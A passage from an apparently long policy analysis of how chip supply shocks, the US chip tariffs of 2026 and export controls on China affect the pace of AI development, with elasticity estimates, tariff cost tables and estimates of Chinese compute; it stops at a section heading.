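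With an even split between compute and software, a trade shock can still affect more than half of AI progress, because the most important software methods pay off mainly in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times, mostly from the transformer and a later rebalancing of model size against training data.

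Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how analysts can mistake the effect of larger training runs for a series of new inventions. This happens when they measure progress against an old method and a newer method's advantage over it grows with scale. Much of that progress would not have appeared if developers had stopped adding compute.

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to about 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure of 20,000 rests on extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. They also left out improvements in data, which may explain most software progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale does. Better data can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 percent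 of the larger model's abilities using 3 percent of the training compute, although the larger model had to be trained first.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the strongest position, that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. If growth in OpenAI's compute slows as the company projects, the model forecasts that AI able to do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability will arrive seven years later than the trend implies. That delay is best treated as an upper limit, because the model assumes that neither human nor AI researchers can make up for missing chips.

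### From compute to research speed

Most estimates fall between that position and no dependence at all, and analysts often summarise them with a power law:

research speed ∝ compute^*p*

If research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power *p*, then doubling compute doubles the speed when *p* is 1, and extra compute does nothing when *p* is 0. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American lab with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart may do research about 1.9 times as fast, if their AI is equally capable. Solving 3.5^*p* = 1.9 gives a *p* of about 0.51. At *p* = 0.5, a lab needs four times the compute to double its speed.

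The power is below 1 because research is hard to divide. Some experiments duplicate others, and some cannot start until earlier results are in. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the tools for splitting up work and combining the results limit how much research effort a field can absorb. Teams of cooperating AI agents are one such tool, so the power may rise as they improve.

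Other methods give somewhat different values of *p*. Forecasters who polled AI researchers concluded that ten times the experimental compute yields about 2.5 times the research effort, which implies *p* = 0.4. Spending data give a higher figure. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, the elasticity of research effort to each input equals that input's share of the budget. One estimate they cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If nearly all the rest buys compute, *p* is at most about 0.67, and duplicated work would lower it.

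Nobody has measured *p* in an experiment. A lab could randomly give some teams more chips or more staff and compare their results, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the compute, twice the people, or both.

### What a cut in deliveries does

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and expects 200 more this year. A trade shock cuts deliveries by 25 percent, so the lab receives 150 and ends the year with 250 units instead of 300. At *p* = 0.5, its research runs at (250/300)^0.5 = 0.91 of the planned speed, a loss of 9 percent. The loss would be 7 percent at *p* = 0.4 and 11 percent at *p* = 0.67.

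The chips already installed reduce the effect of the cut. A quarter of the year's deliveries is only a sixth of the planned stock, and the exponent of 0.5 roughly halves that loss. If the chips arrive evenly through the year, the shortfall starts at zero and the average loss is about 6 percent, or three weeks of research. Installed chips protect a lab less the faster it grows. If this lab had expected only 50 new units, the same 25 percent cut would slow it by 4 percent.

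But the lab also trains its models with less compute, which reduces progress more than the slower research does. Suppose that the lab scales its training runs with its stock of chips, and that its software would normally become three times as efficient in the year. Without the cut, effective compute would grow ninefold, or 3.17 doublings. The cut removes 0.26 doublings through smaller training runs and about 0.09 through slower research. Together, these losses equal 11 percent of the year's progress, or nearly six weeks.

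The lab can avoid much of this for one generation of models by protecting its main training run. If that run uses a tenth of research compute, experiments must shrink by 19 percent instead of 17, so research slows by about 10 percent instead of 9.

The effect after the first year depends on whether the shock lasts and how the lab pays for chips. The table is for a lab that plans to triple its compute every year, with *p* set to 0.5. It shows the stock at the end of each year and, in brackets, how much slower research runs than planned.

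| End of year | Planned stock | 25% cut in year 1 only | 25% cut every year, orders as planned | 25% cut every year, orders in proportion to current stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 250 (9%) | 250 (9%) | 250 (9%) |
| 2 | 900 | 850 (3%) | 700 (12%) | 625 (17%) |
| 3 | 2,700 | 2,650 (1%) | 2,050 (13%) | 1,563 (24%) |

The effect of a one-year cut in chip deliveries fades quickly because later deliveries are so much larger. If the cut continues but the lab keeps ordering what it had planned, the shortfall never exceeds a quarter of the planned stock. The loss compounds only if having fewer chips also leads the lab to order fewer, which could happen if compute brings in the revenue that pays for the next year's chips. A stock that would have tripled each year then grows only 2.5-fold, and the gap widens for as long as the shock lasts.

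Models of economic growth also imply that a lasting fall in the growth of compute matters more than a single loss of chips. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, software progress settles at a rate proportional to the growth of research effort, and software and research effort have lately grown at about the same rate. A lab that loses some chips once slows down for a while, but its pace recovers because the easier discoveries it missed are still available, although it remains behind where it would have been. A permanent fall in the growth of its compute would permanently slow its software progress.

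### What weakens or strengthens the effect

A chip shortage does little to slow a lab that has nowhere to put the chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a data center takes one to two years to build, and a very large one with its own power plant two to three. Local opposition is another obstacle, and developers cancelled at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. A chip delay of a few months might not affect a lab that is still waiting for electricity. In a longer shock, data center construction catches up and chips become the scarce input, because new chip factories take even longer to build.

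A lab can also move chips from customers to research. If the lab in the example planned to split its compute evenly and keeps all 150 units meant for research, it has only 100 left for customers, a third less than planned. Research continues at full speed, but the lab loses sales. It can recover some of that revenue by raising prices, since other labs are probably short of chips too. Investors also provide much of the money labs spend, so a fall in revenue does not immediately reduce chip orders. Moving chips can therefore protect research from a short shock almost completely, but in a long one, the lost revenue and customers start to reduce what the lab can buy.

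The largest developers can outbid other users of AI chips, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's working AI compute, and theirs quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share will reach 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. After that, their compute could grow no faster than chip production. A shock to world supply would therefore slow the leaders more in 2029 than it would now. Progress would still continue, because even constant spending on chips adds to the stock for years.

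Better algorithms can make up for missing chips, as Chinese developers have partly shown, but rivals can often use the same methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that if a technique helps both sides equally, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold. A chip shortage could still push a lab to find methods sooner, but it also limits the experiments the lab can run to find them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* found that even the best techniques of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had little compute, work best at large scale.

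### Can AI improve itself without more chips?

Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, could make progress depend less on the supply of chips. Once AI systems do the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and more capable ones. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI matched top human researchers and took as much compute to run as it does today, a single frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of them.

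Whether this leads to accelerating progress depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. Each doubling of research effort eventually doubles software efficiency *r* times. When AI does all the research and *r* is above 1, each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires, so progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips. When *r* is below 1, progress slows down. Chan and colleagues cite historical estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation if nothing else slowed it. Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60 percent chance that AI would fit more than three years of progress into less than one.

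Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI has already reached this point. Assuming *r* is about 1, they found that each extra point on the capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is about 9 percent per point over the 16 points gained since early 2025, which is below the threshold, and the engineers' estimate is probably too high.

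This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of software progress. If software improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort grows only threefold, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which the 9 percent would exceed. But some measured software progress came from larger training runs and would end if they stopped growing, so the true *r* for a fixed stock of chips would be lower. The calculation is too sensitive to these assumptions to show whether self-improvement can sustain itself.

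The main objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four labs to estimate how easily research labor can replace compute. In its basic model the two are strong substitutes, so many AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. A second version accounts for experiments near the frontier growing with the size of the largest AI models. In that version compute and labor are strong complements, so more AI researchers add almost nothing without more chips. The data are too limited to show which version is right.

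Even a moderate need for experiments would limit the acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) represents research speed as a mixture of labor *L* and compute *K*:

speed = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The more negative *ρ* is, the less one input can substitute for the other. If *K* stays at 1 and *L* grows without limit, the speed approaches 0.5^(1/*ρ*). This maximum is 32 times the starting speed at *ρ* = −0.2, but only about 6 times at *ρ* = −0.4, the value the essay draws from American manufacturing. Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, because researchers can sometimes design a smaller experiment that answers the same question. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought AI could get more out of limited compute by catching bugs and stopping failing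 experiments early. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster overall, but were very uncertain.

A fixed stock of chips could also limit how much algorithmic discoveries improve AI capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which the available training compute caps the gain from any algorithm, so capabilities stop rising however good the algorithms become. They also give a reason to doubt this limit. Developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they were planning larger ones, and with compute fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at the current scale.

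Compute would also affect the pace of research more once research is fully automated, because chips would run both the researchers and the experiments. If experiments contribute 0.5 to the exponent *p* and the number of AI researchers contributes 0.25, *p* rises to 0.75. Suppose a lab with 300 units of compute would reach the tenfold pace in 18 months. With 250 units it would need about 20 and a half months, and with 150 units about 30. So if self-improvement can run on existing chips, a trade shock delays it but doesn't prevent it. But if experiments are the limit, developers would still need more chips to keep accelerating after AI has taken over the research.

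## What have the US chip tariffs of 2026 changed for AI developers?

The chip tariff of 2026 has so far changed almost nothing for developers with data centers in the United States. The 25 percent duty, in force since January 15, does not apply to nearly any chip an American AI company would buy. Developers may still face a much wider tariff, which the government has discussed since August but has not issued.

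### The January tariff

President Trump imposed the duty under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows a president to restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out two phases. The first combines trade talks with a duty on "a very narrow category" of chips. In the second, the president may impose broader tariffs at a higher rate, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production.

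The duty applies to a narrow category of chips, defined by total processing performance and memory bandwidth. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip can read its memory. The category includes chips with a total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, and chips with a total processing performance between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second.

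Nvidia's H200 falls in the first band, with a score of 15,832 (1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, multiplied by 8) and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls in the second. A White House fact sheet names both chips, according to Supply Chain Dive. Most other AI chips fall outside the bands. The older H100 has the same score as the H200, but its memory is too slow. Google's TPUv7 scores about 36,000 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips score at least as much, which is far too high for the duty to apply.

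Even the two covered chips are exempt if the importer will use them in the United States for one of seven purposes, including data centers, research and development, startups, repairs and the public sector. A data center qualifies if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. The definition of research covers almost any systematic work on new products or services. A startup is an "emerging growth company", which in securities law means annual revenue below roughly $1.2 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have too much revenue to qualify as startups, but the biggest data centers they rent easily meet the 100-megawatt requirement.

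### A duty on chips passing through

*President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, explains the duty as a way to collect a fee on sales to China. That fits these terms much better than protecting American factories does. Trump had earlier said he would allow such sales if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. In January the Commerce Department introduced a new licensing policy for these chips, whose conditions include testing by an independent laboratory in the United States before the chips go to China.

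TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip for a Chinese buyer goes to the United States for the test. The importer owes a 25 percent duty when it arrives, or $7,500 on a chip with a declared value of $30,000. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules that out. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but an import duty on the stopover raises the same money as an export tax would.

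Buyers in other countries can have chips shipped directly from Asia and owe no duty. For Chinese developers, the duty makes legal chips more expensive unless Nvidia lowers its price to offset it, but the duty matters less to them than whether Washington grants the licence at all.

### What US data centers have paid

The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units, the customs category that includes servers, in the first half of 2026 and paid almost no duty on them, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. The duty at 25 percent would have been $35.8 billion. Imports do not seem to have slowed. Taiwan and Mexico together sold the country $166 billion of servers in all of 2025, though rising memory prices explain part of the increase since then.

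Hsiao credits the data-center exemption with keeping developers' tariff bills small. The performance bands probably matter more, because most AI servers sold in 2026 contain chips that are too fast to be subject to the duty. If the government ended the exemption but left the bands alone, American developers would pay more for H200s and MI325Xs and little else. They would face a large bill only if the government also set new bands or put a duty on servers in general.

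Data center builders pay the older Section 232 duties on metals. The government raised these to 50 percent for steel and aluminum in 2025 and added copper that August. According to CSIS, it excluded GPU boards and server racks in April 2026, so the duties mainly raise the cost of structural steel and cooling equipment. Buildings, power and cooling make up only about a third of a data center's cost, and metal is a fraction of that.

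### The wider tariff

The proclamation required the Commerce Secretary to report by July 1 on the market for data-center chips, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. The department had not published a report by late August (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*), so companies were planning data centers on the assumption that the exemption would last.

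That month the administration was preparing a tariff that could cover data-center servers, laptops and game consoles, with exemptions based on a company's investment in American chip making, according to Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the policy as "targeted" on September 2. Companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing, and companies that do not build there should expect tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that he would exempt companies that commit to American manufacturing. The difference matters because a company can commit to building a factory years before it produces anything there.

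In late November the government proposed a separate set of tariffs that excludes chips. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) found that 14 economies had "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing and could face duties under Section 301, the law behind the 1987 tariffs on Japan. The proposed rate for China is 20 percent, according to IndustryWeek's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026). The rate for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union would be at most 15 percent, and no tariffs would take effect before a hearing on January 25, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026).

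The notice excludes chips and other goods covered by Section 232, and an annex also excludes IT devices (안, 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*). Yet USTR's case against South Korea relies partly on its memory makers, which have over 70 percent of the world DRAM market. Excess capacity is a strange charge against that industry in 2026, when memory is the scarcest part of an AI chip. Gundermann (2026, *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*) argues that the tariffs would set back American efforts to reduce excess capacity abroad.

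On December 4 Trump broke ground on an expansion of TSMC's Arizona site, then warned that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry. Lee (2026) writes in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that the threat puts new pressure on the memory makers Samsung and SK hynix. The tariffs are still only a threat, and the January duty remains the only chip tariff in force under Section 232.

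### What a wider tariff would cost

The cost depends on how much of a data center the duty covers. If the taxed goods make up a share *s* of the total and the duty is *t*, the total rises by *s* × *t*, and a fixed budget buys less by

*s* × *t* / (1 + *s* × *t*)

For chips alone, *s* is 54 percent, the CSIS figure. For whole machines, CSIS uses figures from the consulting firm McKinsey: 52 percent for servers, 12 percent for storage and 1.5 percent for networking, or 65.5 percent together. The table assumes that buyers bear the whole duty.

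| What the duty covers | Share of total cost | Cost rise at 25% | Fall in what a fixed budget buys, at 25% | The same fall, at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, if the US imports 60% of them | 32.4% | 8.1% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
| Chips, if the US imports all of them | 54% | 13.5% | 11.9% | 35.1% |
| Servers, storage and networking, all imported | 65.5% | 16.4% | 14.1% | 39.6% |

The 60 percent in the first row is CSIS's average for every kind of chip. AI chips come mostly from Taiwan, so the second row is a closer estimate for a tariff on chips alone. The third row fits the August plan best, because a duty on a server applies to its whole value, including the case and assembly. Under the previous section's middle assumption, a lab that had planned to triple its compute in a year but received 14 percent fewer new chips would end the year doing research about 5 percent more slowly than planned.

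A company that has already paid for its building and power connection is worse off than the table suggests, because everything it has left to buy is taxed. With a 25 percent duty, its remaining budget buys 20 percent fewer servers.

Buyers may not bear the whole duty, though. Memory supply limits how many AI chips the world can make, and a tariff in one country does not change that limit. If American buyers take three quarters of the chips and every buyer has a fixed budget, the price before duty must fall by 15 percent for all the chips to sell. Americans would then pay about 6 percent more per chip and get about 6 percent fewer, while foreign buyers would get 18 percent more. Nvidia could afford such a cut, but if it has a waiting list at today's price, it has no reason to make one, and Americans would pay the full 25 percent.

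American developers would still use some of the chips that go abroad, by renting them in countries without the duty. A broad tariff would therefore move data centers out of the United States more than it would slow AI.

### Three published estimates

CSIS analyzed four versions of a wider tariff, using the $2.7 trillion it expects American data centers to cost through 2030. The broadest version produces the headline figure of $1.4 trillion, which is inflated. Exempting bare chips but taxing the products that contain them would save only about a fifth of the cost.

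Exempting Taiwan would leave 15.8 percent of data-center chips exposed, assuming Taiwan supplies the same share of these as of American logic chips in general. CSIS estimates that a 100 percent tariff would then cost $379 billion, but this looks like a mistake, because 15.8 percent of the $1.2 trillion chip bill it uses there is $190 billion. A 25 percent tariff would cost $47 billion, less than 2 percent of the build-out. The last version exempts companies that have American factories or have pledged to build them, and CSIS expects it to cost very little. It is also the closest to what Lutnick has described.

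ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes the tariffs, estimates in *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* that a blanket 25 percent duty would reduce US GDP by 0.19 percent in the first year and by a total of $1.6 trillion over ten years. The duty would raise the average tariff on chips by 22.6 percentage points. ITIF assumes that the price of all information technology rises as much and that each 1 percent price rise cuts purchases by 1.15 percent, so purchases fall 26 percent. It applies this fall to the $48.1 billion of chips that the United States imported directly in 2025 and gets a loss of $12.5 billion, or 3.2 percent of a technology capital stock of $396 billion. Each 1 percent of lost capital lowers GDP by 0.06 percent, which gives the first-year loss.

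The base of $48.1 billion leaves out chips inside servers, which makes the estimate too low. But the estimate also assumes that prices would rise by the full duty, which pushes it up, because chips are only part of the cost of a computer or a phone. The percentage lost is probably too high as well, because $396 billion is implausibly low for a country that bought $166 billion of servers from Taiwan and Mexico in one year. The estimate is a rough guess about the economy and is of little use to an AI developer.

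The third estimate comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the trade group that paid for the CSIS brief. According to Stan, the group calculates that applying the 25 percent rate to data centers would cost the economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs, with about $450 billion of planned capacity cancelled, delayed or built elsewhere. If imports continued at their early 2026 rate, the duty would raise about $72 billion a year. That money would go to the Treasury and is not a loss to the country, so the estimate depends on how many projects companies would drop.

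### Can tariffs bring chip making to the United States?

The argument for tariffs is that the United States depends on foreign chip factories it could lose. According to the proclamation, the country uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of what it needs. A war or blockade around Taiwan would cut off the supply of most AI processors, a far greater danger than a 25 percent price rise. CSIS, which is sceptical of broad tariffs, accepts that the country has a security interest in reducing this dependence.

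According to CSIS, an ordinary logic factory costs 10 percent more to build in the United States than in Taiwan and 35 percent more to run, even after subsidies. Morris Chang, TSMC's retired founder, has said a chip costs 50 percent more to make in Arizona than in Taiwan. For a cheap chip, a gap that large could outweigh a 25 percent duty.

A 25 percent duty on a finished AI chip could far exceed the extra cost of making its processor in America. Suppose the chip sells for $30,000, and its processor costs $1,000 to make in Taiwan and $1,500 in Arizona. The duty would be $7,500, fifteen times the extra cost of making the processor in Arizona. But that processor would still need memory and advanced packaging, and most of that packaging happens in Taiwan. If the chip goes there and comes back, it may well owe the duty anyway.

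Lutnick's plan would give companies a stronger reason to build than a plain tariff would, because one American factory could exempt all of a company's imports. A foundry whose chips would otherwise face $10 billion a year in tariffs can afford to run an expensive plant in Arizona. But an American chip factory takes about a year and a half longer to open than one in Taiwan, and a plant begun now would open around 2030. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the next president could drop the tariff, so a company may reasonably promise a factory, collect the exemption and build slowly.

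Investment pledges have grown. TSMC had promised $265 billion for Arizona by November (Cirrone 2026, *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion*). On December 4 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion, for a potential total of $365 billion (Stimson 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*). It is hard to say how much of this the tariffs caused. TSMC chose Arizona in 2020, and CSIS credits the subsidies of the 2022 CHIPS Act with more than $500 billion of private investment. The tariff threats probably increased the later pledges, but they can't be the reason any factory that opened by 2026 was built.

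CSIS cites projections that American chip-making capacity will triple between 2024 and 2032 and could then supply nearly 30 percent of advanced logic chips, if the incentives continue. One incentive, a 35 percent tax credit for companies that start building chip plants, expires at the end of 2026, and ITIF wants Congress to extend it in place of tariffs. The industry may also be unable to fill 67,000 of the 115,000 jobs it expects to add by 2030. On December 6, Lutnick promised that American chips would cover half of domestic use, up from under 2 percent when Trump took office, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand*. His starting point is much lower than the proclamation's 10 percent, presumably because he counted differently, so his target is hard to compare with the projections.

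Memory is further behind. SK hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory, and Lee reports that mass production should start in the second half of 2029. Its subsidiary Solidigm had also planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in New York State for flash memory, which data centers use for storage. Solidigm expected sales from its factory in Dalian, China, to help pay for them, but expanding that factory required American equipment, and Washington did not grant the export licences. Solidigm has therefore cancelled the New York plants, which are the kind of factory US tariffs are supposed to attract.

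## How far have export controls slowed AI development in China?

According to the writer Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but its best AI models are only six to nine months ahead. Export controls explain part of both gaps. They have probably slowed Chinese developers less than the compute gap would suggest, because those developers have rented chips abroad, bought smuggled ones and learned from American models.

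### The rules since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make advanced chips, and it normally refused to grant one. A chip needed a licence only if it met both of two thresholds: a total processing performance of 4,800, and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for data moving between chips. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, which had the processing power of its A100 and H100 but moved data between chips at only 400 gigabytes a second. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), this gap in the rule made the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek possible.

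A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-speed threshold, which ended sales of both chips. It also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, had about 15 percent of the H100's peak processing power, but its fast memory let it run trained models much better than one would expect from processing power alone.

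In December 2024 the bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chip-making equipment. According to RAND, Chinese companies had already stockpiled enough of this memory for the next few years. The Biden administration's last big rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and controlled exports of some models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that sales to Chinese companies abroad still needed a licence, and the bureau repeated this on May 31, 2026.

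US policy on individual chips tightened and then loosened. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence, then agreed that summer to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying the chip. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips like the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's peak processing power. The rule requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users and applicants to list any remote users from China and seven other places.

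Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that export controls barred them from buying. For example, a data center in Malaysia could import Nvidia's best chips and let a developer in Beijing train models on them over the internet.

The rule of November 19, 2026 closes most of this route. Exporters now need a licence to send an advanced chip anywhere in the world if they know it will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 has 15,832, so the limit is about 760 H100s, much too few to train a frontier model. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, and the rule also applies when an existing data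 center takes on Chinese customers later. Data centers already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. Commerce Secretary Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Foreign foundries will find it harder to make advanced chips for Chinese designers. The rule formally repeals most of the 2025 framework.

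A few days later the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers, and six other companies in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed had reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia. The department could legally have blocked such a buyer earlier, so weak enforcement probably undermined the controls as much as gaps in the rules did.

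### How much compute China has

No one publishes a count of the AI chips available to Chinese companies, so analysts estimate it from sales records, shipping data and satellite images. The table adds up the main sources, using rough conversions to H100-equivalents.

| Source of compute | Published estimate | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend chips sold by March 2026 | 907,000 of the 910C and 600,000 of the 910B | 0.9 million |
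| Nvidia A800 and H800, sold before the 2023 ban | 790,000 chips | 0.25 to 0.8 million |
| Nvidia H20 and B20, projected sales to the end of 2025 | 1.9 million chips | up to 0.3 million |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | over 1.5 gigawatts | about 1 million or more |
| Chips rented abroad in 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents | 1 million |

The Huawei figures come from Cottier and Bye (2026), *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They rate the 910C at 0.76 of an H100, and the table gives the 910B half of that because a 910C joins two 910B processors. The legal Nvidia sales come from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which projected them before the 2025 interruption in H20 sales. For smuggling, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a figure of 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so that is enough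 power for roughly a million H100s, or for more total computing power if many of the chips are newer. The rental figure comes from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which also forecast, before the November rule, that rented compute would reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

Together these sources provide 3.5 to 4 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of them made by Huawei. The table leaves out smaller Chinese chip makers and everything Huawei has sold since March. Even so, China's AI developers seem to depend mainly on Nvidia, four years after Washington began restricting its sales to them. If the November rule ended all foreign rentals, Chinese companies would lose more than a quarter of this compute, which is also the fastest-growing part.

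China has plenty of electricity and can build large data centers quickly, but it has few good chips to put in them. Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in the country. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips it probably holds. From this they estimated the campus's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much.

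In 2025 CSIS argued that China's total number of chips matters less than whether it can gather enough in one place for a single developer to match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000. Huawei's cluster at Horinger now has around 113,000 chips, but they are weaker than American ones, and the American frontier has since grown tenfold.

Huawei also makes far less computing power each year than Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the difference at about 25 times. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates Huawei's output at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even if Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a much lower figure for 2026, 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, compared with 6.89 million on the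 American side. The upper end of that range is only about half a million 910Cs, so the estimates differ mainly in how many chips Huawei is expected to make. All three put Huawei's output below 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2026.

Chinese companies also have less money to spend, so controls explain only part of the gap. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a House committee that both limited capital and the controls had held back Chinese AI startups. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Alibaba might spend more if it could buy better chips, but even without controls the United States would probably still have several times more compute than China.

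### Two forecasts for 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates the compute gap under two American policies. It measures the gap as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

In the transactional scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the government enforces the new limits on remote access, stops smuggling and takes back the H200 licences. Rhodium considers neither policy sensible unless the illegal routes are closed. The results for 2030 depend on whether China manages to expand its own chip production.

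| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If total American compute is the same in both scenarios, Chinese companies in 2027 would have about 58 percent as much compute under the strict policy as under the transactional one. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute (the middle assumption used earlier), their research would be about 24 percent slower. By 2030, it would be 46 percent slower if Chinese chip production is weak.

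Critics of strict controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry faster. In the worst case for strict controls, they guarantee strong Chinese production while a transactional policy guarantees weak production. Even then, Rhodium's figures put the 2030 gap at five times under both policies, and the 2027 gap is wider under strict controls. The critics' argument therefore has to rest on what happens after 2030, when a self-sufficient China would no longer depend on American policy.

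Rhodium expects something between the two scenarios, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers on technology keep changing.

### How far behind Chinese models are

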